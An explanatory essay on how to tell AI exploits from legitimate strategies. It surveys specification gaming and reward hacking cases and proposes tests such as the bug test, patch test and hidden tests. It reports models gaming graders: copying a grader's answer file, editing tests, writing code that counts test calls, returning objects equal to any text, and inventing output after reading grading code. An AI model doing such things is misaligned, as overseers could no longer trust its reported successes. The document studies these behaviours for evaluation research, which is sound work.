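# Tests for telling an AI exploit from a legitimate strategy

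## What has to be classified and what a test must do

In artificial intelligence, an exploit is a solution that succeeds through a flaw in the task's setup. A legitimate strategy is a solution that counts as doing the task, however odd it looks. People often disagree about which label a solution deserves. These disagreements are hardest to settle when nobody foresaw the solution, because nobody wrote a rule for it.

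The same process produces both exploits and legitimate strategies. In reinforcement learning, the training method behind many of the best-known cases, a program (the "agent") acts by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high numerical reward. Nothing in this process checks how the behaviour earned its reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, write that optimisation "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". Somebody outside the training process has to tell the two apart, and published results can depend on how they do it. METR, a research group, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete half the time. Its estimate for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when it scored flagged exploits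 as failures, and beyond the reliable range of its test when it scored them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

### The arm that flipped the brick

The standard example comes from a paper by the AI laboratory DeepMind, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). The team trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a red Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a blue one, with 7.5 seconds for each attempt. They first tried a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else. The arm learned nothing, because random movement almost never ends in a stack. So the team added smaller rewards, called shaping rewards, for steps along the way. In the published version, the arm received 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it.

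A program cannot measure "grasping" directly, so the team used the brick's height, since a brick well above the table is presumably in the gripper. In one intermediate version, however, the program measured height from the wrong point on the brick, its bottom face. When a brick lies upside down, that face is a full brick's height above the table. The arm learned to flip the brick over and collected the grasping reward without picking it up.

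The case is simple enough to fix the vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | In the stacking task |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | whoever set the task and whose purpose it serves | Popov's team |
| Intended outcome | the result the designer wanted the specification to bring about | the red brick sits on the blue one |
| Environment | the world in which the system acts | the simulated arm, bricks and table, and the physics software that moves them |
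| Reward | the number that training pushes upwards | payments for reaching, grasping and stacking |
| Proxy | the measured quantity that stands in for the intended outcome | the height of the red brick's bottom face |
| Evaluator | the person, program or model that judges success; a "grader" when it is automatic | the code that computes the reward |
| Specification | everything that tells the system what to do: reward or score, environment, instructions and rules | the reward, the simulation and the time limit |

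Height was a proxy here for holding, which was itself a proxy for progress towards a stack. The term "specification" is deliberately broad because it is often unclear which part of a task contains the flaw. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into flawed rewards and flawed environments, but concede that the boundary is fuzzy. They class one case as an environment flaw because the researchers fixed the environment, and note that the same behaviour would have counted as a reward flaw if the researchers had added a penalty to the reward instead.

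Popov and colleagues mention the flip in half a sentence, next to two other surprises from the same stage of the work. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. This looks like clumsiness rather than an exploit, since the arm did hold the brick but got no further. In the other, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. This case is harder to classify, because the arm did exactly what the grasping reward was for, and the fault lay in how the rewards added up. Of the three, only the flip is clearly an exploit, which is probably why it became famous. It was also temporary, and with the corrected reward and further changes to the training, the arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

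In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, according to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026). They doubted that the move was good but had no reason to doubt that it was legitimate, because the rules of Go allow it, it helped AlphaGo win the game, and DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win.

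### DeepMind's definition, and the spectrum

The flip became famous through *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a blog post by nine DeepMind researchers who had gathered around 60 such cases. The post defines specification gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Behaviour must meet both conditions to count. An arm that waves about at random is merely failing, because it neither satisfies the specification nor achieves the intended outcome. Flipping the brick counts because it satisfies the specification (the bottom face is high) without producing a stack. The post compares this to a student who gets the right answers by copying another's homework and learns nothing.

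Many researchers call the same thing "reward hacking" when a system optimises a reward or score, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) formally defines that term. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner note in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) that some people use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including by a trained model in use.

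The definition depends on the words "intended outcome", and Krakovna and colleagues note that intentions differ with the purpose of the exercise. A researcher testing a learning algorithm, say on Atari video games, wants to know whether the algorithm can find behaviour that scores highly. Exploiting a loophole doesn't matter to that researcher and is even a good sign, since it shows that the algorithm is powerful. The same behaviour is a problem for someone who wants a robot arm to stack bricks. They argue that in that case the specification is at fault and the algorithm worked as it should.

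Behaviour alone cannot show whether something is specification gaming. If the designer's only purpose was to see whether the algorithm could increase the reward, then the flip achieved the intended outcome and, under the definition, was not specification gaming. The video of the arm would be the same whatever the purpose, so a verdict has to name the designer and the purpose it assumes. Some disagreements over particular cases may arise because two people have different purposes in mind.

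Designers cannot easily remove the difficulty by writing the intended outcome into the reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for the stacking task, the reward would also have to require that the brick's top face is above its bottom face and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue brick. A designer can easily forget one of these conditions. A stronger algorithm is more likely to find the gap, so a specification that worked well enough for a weak system may fail with a better one.

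They admit that unexpected solutions "lie on a spectrum" and that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". Their diagram orders solutions by how correct the specification is, with the flipped brick at one end and Move 37 at the other.

These are two separate claims, and the second does not follow from the first. Temperature is also a spectrum, and thermometers can measure it. The first claim, that some cases lie in between, seems right; the arm that never let go of its brick is one. The second, that there is no objective method, is about the methods available in 2020, and the diagram's axis does not supply one. Designers usually find out that a specification was incorrect by seeing a solution that nobody wanted, so they must already have judged a solution before they can place it on the axis. Six years later, Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, still leave it to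 human experts to tell a breakthrough from an exploit.

### What a usable test needs

A test classifies a solution as an exploit or a legitimate strategy. It is useful only if it can help someone who was not already sure of the answer.

A test needs stated inputs. A video of the arm shows that there is no stack, but learning why the arm flipped the brick requires reading the reward code. Two people who look at different evidence can reach opposite verdicts without either making an error. Sometimes a single run is not enough evidence. In one experiment by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a language model plays a customer service agent told to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. A model that is after good ratings will leave the link out when the customer is angry, but one missing link could be an oversight. So they measure the difference between how often the model omits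 the link with belligerent customers and with friendly ones. The input is the whole set of conversations, and the test gives no verdict on any single one.

A test also needs a procedure that two people could follow with the same result, and there is some evidence that this is achievable. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of shortcuts in AI-written code, had an outside annotator apply written guidelines to 305 records of coding runs without seeing the study's existing labels. The annotator's judgments matched the labels in 97.0% of cases on whether a run contained a shortcut (kappa 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but in only 78.5% on which kind of shortcut it was. Agreement among three AI reviewers in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) also fell when the labels were finer. Their kappas were 0.82 and 0.76, in two settings, when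 they only had to flag or clear a piece of work, but between 0.60 and 0.63 when they chose from four labels, which separated "honest" from "uncertain" and a hack from an attempted one.

Reviewers answer yes-or-no questions more consistently than they sort cases into finer categories. It is less clear how far this applies to tasks other than coding. Exploits are easier to detect in code because the record shows when a program prints the expected answers or somebody has edited a test file. Reviewers who share a blind spot can also agree on a wrong answer, and the study of research agents itself distinguishes agreement from correctness.

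A test should establish more than that we did not want the behavior, and this is the requirement that proposed tests most often fail. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count a high-scoring action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it. This is a reasonable description of the subject, but it adds almost nothing as a test, because whether the action was unintended is what is in dispute. "Unintended" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody had the action in mind, which would make AlphaGo's Move 37 gaming, or that the action was contrary to what the designer wanted, which leaves whoever asked the question to answer it.

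Each of the paper's eight experimental settings has its own concrete rule, which is much better than the general definition. In the data-entry setting, the model has to complete a set of tasks, each described in its own text file, and one of the files is empty. The model knows that the grader checks only that every task has an answer in the right basic format. It has gamed the specification if its answer to the empty task passes the check and does not mention that the description is missing. Two strangers could apply that rule to a transcript and agree. The rule is also based on what happened, rather than only on whether somebody was displeased, as the general definition is. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code and then invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

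The rule works because the researchers dug the hole themselves and knew what falling into it would look like. Nobody had such a rule ready for the flipped brick. For solutions that come as a surprise, a test has to be general enough to exist beforehand and still definite enough to give an answer. Six candidates recur in arguments over such cases:

- The bug test: does the solution depend on the environment behaving differently from what its builders meant?
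- The patch test: does the solution keep working when someone removes the suspected flaw or changes the setting to the real one?
- The outcome test: did the system achieve the intended outcome, or only the proxy?
- The blind-spot test: would the evaluator still give credit after seeing everything relevant?
- The permission test: did the solution use only actions that the task allowed, expressly or by clear implication?
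- The endorsement test: would the designers, fully informed and after reflection, accept the solution?

The tests differ in how much they depend on the designer's reaction of "we did not want this". The patch test depends on it least, since anyone who can change the task and run it again can see whether the solution survives. The outcome test refers to what the designer wanted, but the designer could have written down that result before anyone saw the solution. The endorsement test has no such result to check against. It adds something to the designer's first reaction only if full information and reflection could change that reaction.

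## Does the solution depend on a bug?

The bug test checks whether a strange solution earned its score through a glitch. The tester finds the event that the score depends on, traces it to the code or physics that produced it, and compares what the code or physics did with what its builders meant to model. If the two differ, and the solution would not have earned its score without the difference, the solution is an exploit.

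Whoever applies the test needs the program, or at least a reliable account of it, and must also know what the builders intended. The program is usually easier to obtain.

### Box surfing

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders scored 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but the reward included no term for objects.

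The hiders learned to build forts out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move. The researchers thought this would be the last stage, but after 380 million games, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box across the arena to the fort.

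The first two steps of the bug test are easy here. The seekers scored because they saw the hiders, which they could do because they rode a moving box to the fort. The box moved because the program let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, and anything the agent gripped moved with it. An agent standing on a box could therefore grip the box and move both.

The third step is harder. The movement rule did what it was written to do, but it is not obvious that anyone had considered agents standing on boxes. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote in its blog post on the experiment that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. That does not show that OpenAI meant to rule them out.

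Baker and colleagues treat surfing as both a flaw and a strategy. In their closing discussion, they list it among the "small inaccuracies" that agents exploited, and they call such behaviours unwanted. Yet the six strategies that make up their main result include both surfing and the hiders' defence against it, locking every box. Two of the six strategies therefore exist only because of something they describe as a flaw.

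### Errors, simplifications and unwritten constraints

Part of the trouble is that people use "bug" for three different things.

A coding error is a piece of code that doesn't do what its author meant it to do. The flipped-brick solution depended on one, because the reward code measured height from the wrong point.

A simplification is a departure from reality that the builders knowingly accept, usually because the accurate version would be slow or expensive. Some cases fall between an error and a simplification. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders in Baker's arena also found they could push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle and force it through the wall, where the seekers could not use it. The builders surely meant the walls to be solid. But physics software calculates collisions approximately, and its makers know this, so it is debatable whether anyone made a mistake.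 The verdict is the same either way, because the trick relied on an object passing through a wall.

An unwritten constraint is a rule that nobody put into the program because nobody thought it necessary. In early versions of hide-and-seek, the arena had no edge. The hiders used their head start to grab a wall, then backed away from the seekers forever, holding the wall in front of them, and always won. Nothing malfunctioned, but the builders had assumed the game would stay in one place. They later added walls, and the published version also has a penalty of 10 for agents that stray too far outside an 18-metre square.

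Each kind of flaw calls for different evidence. Evaluators can check for a coding error by comparing the code with its documentation or with the obvious purpose of the line. They can check for a simplification by comparing the simulation with what it simulates. For an unwritten constraint, they can often only ask the builders, who tend to discover the constraint when they see an agent violate it.

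### A learned copy of Doom

The bug test works best when the environment is meant to copy something else. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained neural networks on the recordings to predict what would happen next. They then trained a controller, the small program that chooses the moves, entirely inside those predictions.

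In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some runs. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a particular way, which is impossible in the real game. The controller survived because the networks predicted no fireball where the game would have produced one.

Anyone can reach this verdict without asking Ha and Schmidhuber about their intentions, because they meant the networks to reproduce an existing game that anyone can run. They ran it themselves at several settings of temperature, a parameter that controls how much randomness the networks' predictions contain.

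| Temperature during training | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| Random moves, no training | – | 210 |

At a setting of 0.10, the controller had a near-perfect score in the learned model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. It needed no trick to score well in the model, because at that setting the monsters there failed to fire whatever it did. At 1.15, it comfortably passed the 750 steps that count as solving the real game.

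The learned model at 1.15 was still wrong in many ways. For example, it could not keep track of how many monsters there were. But a controller can learn a sound strategy in an inaccurate environment, so a solution counts as an exploit only if its score depends on the flaw.

The Doom case also shows that designers may know about a simplification without knowing exactly where it will cause errors. Ha and Schmidhuber knew their model was approximate, and they explain that it will tend to be wrong in situations unlike its training data. They did not know in advance which situations those would be, and the controller found some of them.

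### Two ways to score in Q\*bert

In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained networks to play Atari games by making random changes to a network and combining the changes that scored best. They found two notable solutions in Q\*bert, a game where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms.

In one Q\*bert solution, the agent stops trying to complete the level and waits for an enemy to come close. It then jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life but earns enough points for the kill to gain it back, then repeats the process. This loop uses only ordinary rules of the game, in which enemies chase the player, kills earn points, and points earn lives. The bug test therefore counts it as a legitimate strategy, even though most people wouldn't say that an agent that doesn't try to finish the level is good at Q\*bert.

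In the other solution, the agent completes the first level and then hops around, seemingly at random. The game fails to move on to the second level, the platforms blink, and the agent collects close to a million points before time runs out. The trick is unreliable, since the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation games, so it averaged about 263,000. The other two training runs with the same method averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

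Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this a bug, probably rightly, but they also write that they do not know why it happens, so nobody had carried out the second step of the test. They inferred the bug from its symptoms, since a designer is unlikely to want a completed level to hang while the score keeps climbing. Such inferences are often good enough. They are weakest when a solution is merely strange, because the only symptom is then that observers did not expect it, which was also true of AlphaGo's Move 37, a legitimate move.

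### When mathematics sets the standard

Mathematics allows a stricter standard. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an automatic grader, called a verifier, scores the results. The paper reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the verifier instead of genuine solutions.

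The clearest case was the first problem they tried, which was to find a function *f* that makes a certain ratio as large as possible. The overlap between *f* and a copy of itself shifted by *t* is the integral of *f*(*x*)*f*(*x*+*t*). The ratio is the smallest overlap for any shift between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the total area under |*f*|. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible ratio lies between 0.37 and 0.411.

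A computer usually estimates an integral by sampling the function at a limited number of points. This works well for smooth functions but can fail badly for functions that vary wildly between the samples. When the team let AlphaEvolve propose any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the estimate and received an impossibly high score. A theorem rules out ratios above 0.411, so if the grader reports a higher one, either the grader or the theorem must be wrong.

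The bug test depends least on opinion in this case, because the integral has a definite value and the grader reported a different one. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size. A program can calculate the integral of such a function exactly, so the grader's result would match the true value.

On another problem, the team knowingly accepted such a gap. They compared a fast grader that used ordinary rounded arithmetic, which they describe as leaky, with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. But rounding does not always spoil a result. One of their problems asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. Because of rounding, the best arrangement a computer finds may still contain tiny overlaps. The team accepted arrangements whose total overlap was below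 roughly 10⁻²⁰, because at that point they could prove that an exact arrangement exists, so the solution does not depend on the grader's inaccuracy.

Even in mathematics, somebody has to choose the problem. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, gives mathematicians the job of designing graders whose scores "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". Once the mathematician's intention has settled which quantity the grader should compute, whether the grader computed it correctly is a matter of fact.

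### Whose intention, and when

Most environments have no theorem to appeal to. A program has a bug only relative to what somebody wanted it to do, since the program itself does whatever its code makes it do. The bug test therefore still requires asking about intentions.

It can be hard to tell whether a solution depends on a bug, as in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one soldier. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments the rewards were rising and training seemed to be going to plan. When the team looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control", at which point the game's built-in AI took over their units and fought quite competently.

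The team fixed this by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI could not step in. Dharna and colleagues class the case as a flaw in the environment, not in the reward, only because the team chose that fix. They say much the same about the hiders who ran away forever, where the fix involved both new walls and a new penalty.

This is awkward for the bug test if "bug" means only that the environment misbehaved. Suppose two teams see the same agents do the same thing in the same program. One team moves the boundary and concludes that its agents exploited a bug. The other adds a penalty and concludes that there was no bug, only a badly chosen reward. Both teams should reach the same verdict, because their agents found the same solution.

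It is better to ask what the builders believed before they saw the solution. Foerster's team believed a rising reward meant that its own agents were learning to fight. That belief was false regardless of which repair the team chose.

Checking the whole specification for errors, including the reward code, also helps. Otherwise the flipped brick would pass, because the simulated physics worked correctly. But the test cannot cover every reward that leads to bad results. StarCraft agents repeatedly collected points from enemies whose shields grew back, even though the reward code worked as written.

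This test is still weakest when constraints are unwritten. Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which seekers collect food and hiders protect it. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers, who were still frozen during the preparation period, into a corner and walled them in with boxes. In a playground game, this would be cheating. The researchers were completely surprised and delighted. They describe the strategy as extremely efficient and effective, and present it as further evidence that competition produces complex behaviour.

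The program had no rule against shoving a frozen opponent, just as it once had no rule against running away forever. The researchers treated the missing rule against running away as a flaw, but saw the missing rule against shoving as an opportunity. There may be good reasons for this, since running away ruined the game and trapping the seekers arguably made it more interesting. But those are reasons to prefer one result over the other, and the bug test was supposed to identify exploits without relying on such preferences.

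Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant to real-world systems, though some people doubt this because those systems don't run inside simulators. They give the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to walk, but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In their view, the underlying problem is a false assumption about how the environment works, and designers make such assumptions about real systems too. For example, a designer of traffic-control software might assume that the road network's computers have no security holes, without ever having considered the question.

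This is a good reply, but it makes the test harder to apply. Physics has no bugs, so when evolved circuits exploit physical effects that nobody had modelled, we can only compare them with what people assumed. Some false assumptions should not count, either. Baker's team assumed that locking away the ramps would end the contest, and Go commentators assumed that Move 37 was a mistake. Those were beliefs about which strategies succeed, and overturning them is much of the point of using AI. Under the bug test, only false beliefs about how the environment works can make a solution an exploit. Box surfing overturned both kinds of belief, which may be why its discoverers reported it as both a strategy and a flaw.

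## Does it still work when the flaw is removed or the setting is real?

The bug test requires an explanation of how a solution earns its score, and sometimes nobody has one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, for example, never learned why the platforms in Q\*bert blinked. In the patch test, the tester instead removes the suspected flaw and runs the unchanged solution again. If the score drops sharply, the solution probably depended on the flaw.

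A tester who can't find the flaw can sometimes try the solution in the setting the designer cares about, as Ha and Schmidhuber did when they ran their Doom controllers in the real game.

### Measuring the drop

In an invented example, a simulated robot crosses a room in 90 of 100 attempts. The tester suspects that its feet sink into the floor and that the physics software pushes them back out, which moves the robot forward. When the tester makes the floor solid, the same robot, without further training, crosses in only 30 of 100 attempts.

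A drop of 60 points looks damning, but perhaps any change to the floor would trip this robot. So the tester puts the flaw back and makes a control change, one that has nothing to do with sinking feet, such as a slightly more slippery floor. What matters is how much more the patch hurts than the control does:

excess drop = (original − patched) − (original − control) = control − patched

| | Original | Patched | Control | Drop from patch | Drop from control | Excess drop |
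|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 90 | 30 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Robot B | 90 | 30 | 35 | 60 | 55 | 5 |

Both robots lose 60 points when the floor becomes solid. Robot A copes with the slippery floor, so most of its loss probably comes from the missing flaw. Robot B falls over on almost any new floor. Its extra drop of 5 points could easily be chance with only 100 attempts.

This comparison is reliable only if the control change is about as large as the repair. A slightly slippery floor may be a much gentler change than a rewritten collision routine, and there is no general rule for matching the two. It also helps to test the repaired floor with a robot that is known to walk properly. If that robot fails too, the patch has broken the task.

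Such precautions also matter for software, where a patch often means replacing the grader. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of automatic graders used in training, found that reliability varied by 41 points across widely used implementations, mostly because of how they handled whitespace. A new grader could therefore mark a correct answer wrong because of a stray space.

### Re-running and retraining

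Popov's robot arm stacked bricks reliably after the team corrected the reward. But the team had retrained the arm, so its success is no evidence of how the earlier brick-flipping arm would have scored under the new reward. A patch test would have to score that earlier arm under the new reward without retraining it.

Language-model agents are an in-between case because they can find a different solution on each run without retraining. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks and recorded every command. One task required OpenAI's o3 to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, but it found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. When Thaman made that file inaccessible, o3 solved the task legitimately.

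Across all the models and tasks, a set of such repairs cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. A tester who looked only at the success rate might conclude that no agent had exploited a flaw. Yet o3's original solution, which copied the answers from a particular file, would have failed once that file was gone. Re-running an agent shows whether it can succeed without the flaw, but to find out whether a particular solution depended on the flaw, the tester has to re-run that solution.

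Retraining an agent after fixing a flaw shows whether the fix worked. During the development of *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent in training learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging them. The researchers added a style check, and the exploit did not return in later training runs.

### From the simulator to the robot

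Roboticists were running patch tests in the 1990s, because a controller evolved in simulation has to work on a real machine. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved controllers for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They used three levels of random noise in the simulated sensors and motors: none, the amount measured on the real robot, and double that amount. They then ran the controllers on the real robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of 10. With realistic noise, the average scores were 8.0 for avoiding obstacles and 7.8 for driving towards a lamp. Average scores at the other noise levels were between 5.4 and 6.8.

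One controller from the noise-free simulation always turned exactly 90 degrees, which took it safely round the room forever. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it strayed from the circuit and ran into things because the controller was blind on one side.

Another controller relied on simulated noise that was absent in reality. Each of its two light sensors drove the wheel on the opposite side, but when the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors got slightly too little light to drive the wheels together. In the simulation with double noise, random fluctuations sometimes raised both readings enough to move the robot forward. The real robot jittered from side to side and occasionally backed into the rear wall.

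Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997) turned the patch test into a training method. Some parts of a simulation model something real, while others, which Jakobi calls "implementation aspects", exist only because the program has to do something at that point. A controller that depends on implementation aspects will probably fail on the real robot. The remedy is to vary those aspects at random from one trial to the next, so that relying on them doesn't help. Varying them only within each trial isn't enough, because a controller can learn to use noise that is always present, as the lamp-seeker did.

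Jakobi tried this on a T-shaped maze. The robot passed a light on one side of the corridor and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulation used two plain corridors with no junction, and partway through each trial the program moved the robot from the first to the second. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so the program made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. The evolved controller then succeeded in all 60 trials in real mazes of three widths.

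Roboticists now call the general technique domain randomisation. They train a controller in many versions of a simulator, with settings such as friction and weight drawn at random. Somebody still has to think of what to vary, and Jakobi calls finding the implementation aspects the most difficult part. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that current practice typically varies a fixed list of parameters and so misses effects such as the way surfaces give under contact. *PolySim* (2025) trains humanoid controllers across several simulators, which makes it harder for them to rely on a quirk of any one, and then tests them in an unfamiliar simulator and on a real robot. The controllers could still learn to rely on a simplification that all the simulators share.

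Even a careful transfer to reality usually lowers scores. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five control systems on a cheap robot arm and on a detailed simulation of it, using the same weights and matching object arrangements. Each system made 45 attempts in each setting.

| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% |
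| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

Of 225 pairs of attempts, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. The 57 should not be counted as exploits. Hickok attributes the low real scores on tasks that involved putting objects in a bin largely to the weight of the real bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and so easier to knock out of place. The systems had benefited from an error in the simulation, but the four learned ones seem to have been clumsy rather than cheating, because they had trained on recordings of people operating the simulated arm, not by searching for high scores.

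A system can also score lower in simulation than in reality. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one system stacked dishes in 100% of real attempts and 34% of simulated ones, so a flaw in the simulator cannot explain its real-world success. Moving between simulation and reality changes hundreds of things at once. A drop in score therefore combines the effect of any dependence on a flaw with the effects of every other mismatch, and there is seldom a control that could separate them.

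### Hidden tests for code

In programming tasks, testers can often remove one suspected source of answers. The US standards agency NIST reported in 2025 that the evaluation company Scale AI had caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. Hugging Face also hosts much legitimate material, so a good control would be to block a comparable site without the answers. Other agents had found information about later versions of the code in a project's saved history. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deleting such history before training starts.

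The more common method is to keep some tests hidden. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. The researchers measured the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. One agent submitted a 2,900-line program as a compiler, but it was really a table of memorised test inputs. Hidden tests are very good at exposing this kind of memorisation.

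Zhao and colleagues go further and treat any positive gap as reward hacking. They argue that the written task already requires the features to work together, and that a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests. This shows that a program with a gap is deficient, but not that it exploited anything. Combining features is harder than getting each to work alone, so an honest but mediocre programmer would also leave a gap. The gaps were larger for weaker models and longer programs, as one would expect from mediocre work.

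A third set of tests, covering individual features again but with new inputs, would help here. The compiler that memorised its tests would fail, while a program whose features work separately but clash in combination would pass, so its gap would look like unfinished work.

Hidden tests can also miss bad solutions. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found partial solutions that passed both the visible and hidden tests, which shared the same poor spread of cases. Hidden tests can be unfair too, if they require something the task never stated. *Beam* uses AI judges to check for this, and to check whether a passing solution exploited a gap in the tests.

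### Renaming the trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest patch test among these studies in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They gave language models puzzles that describe some trains and their cars, label each train eastbound or westbound, and ask for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual grader checks only that the answer labels the trains correctly, so a model can also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

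Helff and colleagues score each answer on the original puzzle and then on a copy in which every train and car has a new name. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of specific trains fails because their names have changed. No control is necessary, since new names cannot affect a rule that doesn't mention names.

On the 250 hardest puzzles, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Nano gave 184 answers that passed the first check and failed the second. The usual grader would have accepted about three-quarters of its answers, but only 3% were real solutions. The larger GPT-5 gave one answer that passed only the first check, and the older GPT-4o gave none. GPT-5 Mini gave none at its lowest reasoning effort, 18 at medium and 59 at high. Some of these answers were harder to spot by eye because they looked like proper rules, but their conditions were long lists of particular cars.

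To find out where the habit came from, the team also trained two copies of a model for about 500 steps, one with the usual grader and one with the renaming grader. With the usual grader, the gap between the two scores opened halfway through training and reached about 3.5 points out of 10, while with the renaming grader it stayed near zero.

Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could still list the eastbound trains by describing each one's cars in full, and that answer would survive renaming.

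### Tasks that nobody can solve honestly

The patch test removes the flaw and checks whether the solution fails. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) instead removes the honest solution and checks whether the model passes anyway.

ImpossibleBench takes coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, a test that expected 4 might now expect 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both. The instructions tell the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so a model that follows these instructions should score zero.

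Each version has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which uses self-contained puzzles. A language model wrote the alterations, so the researchers checked that both the original correct fix and an empty fix failed the new tests on the SWE-bench tasks. They discarded 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because one of those fixes still passed. They had no standard solutions for LiveCodeBench and did not run this check there.

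GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that counted how many times a test had called it and changed its answer based on the count, or created an object that compared as equal to any text.

Some passes are not exploits. When the researchers hid the tests, passes fell to near zero, and most of the remaining ones came from models that had written unusually accommodating code. Those models couldn't have been exploiting tests they had never seen. The wording of the task matters too. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt told models to follow the description and also to pass all the tests, so a model that passed obeyed one instruction but disobeyed the other.

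Impossible tasks also measure a model's tendency to cheat, whereas the patch test checks a particular solution. If a model cheats on three-quarters of the impossible tasks, its other work deserves a close look, but the model may well have solved the ordinary versions honestly.

### Depending on something and being entitled to it

A sound solution can fail the patch test because it is specialised. If a task guarantees that every list will be in alphabetical order, a search program may rely on that, and it will break when a tester shuffles the lists. A control change that keeps the lists in order would not affect the program, so the excess drop would be large. That drop would show that the program depends on the order of the lists, but not that it cheats.

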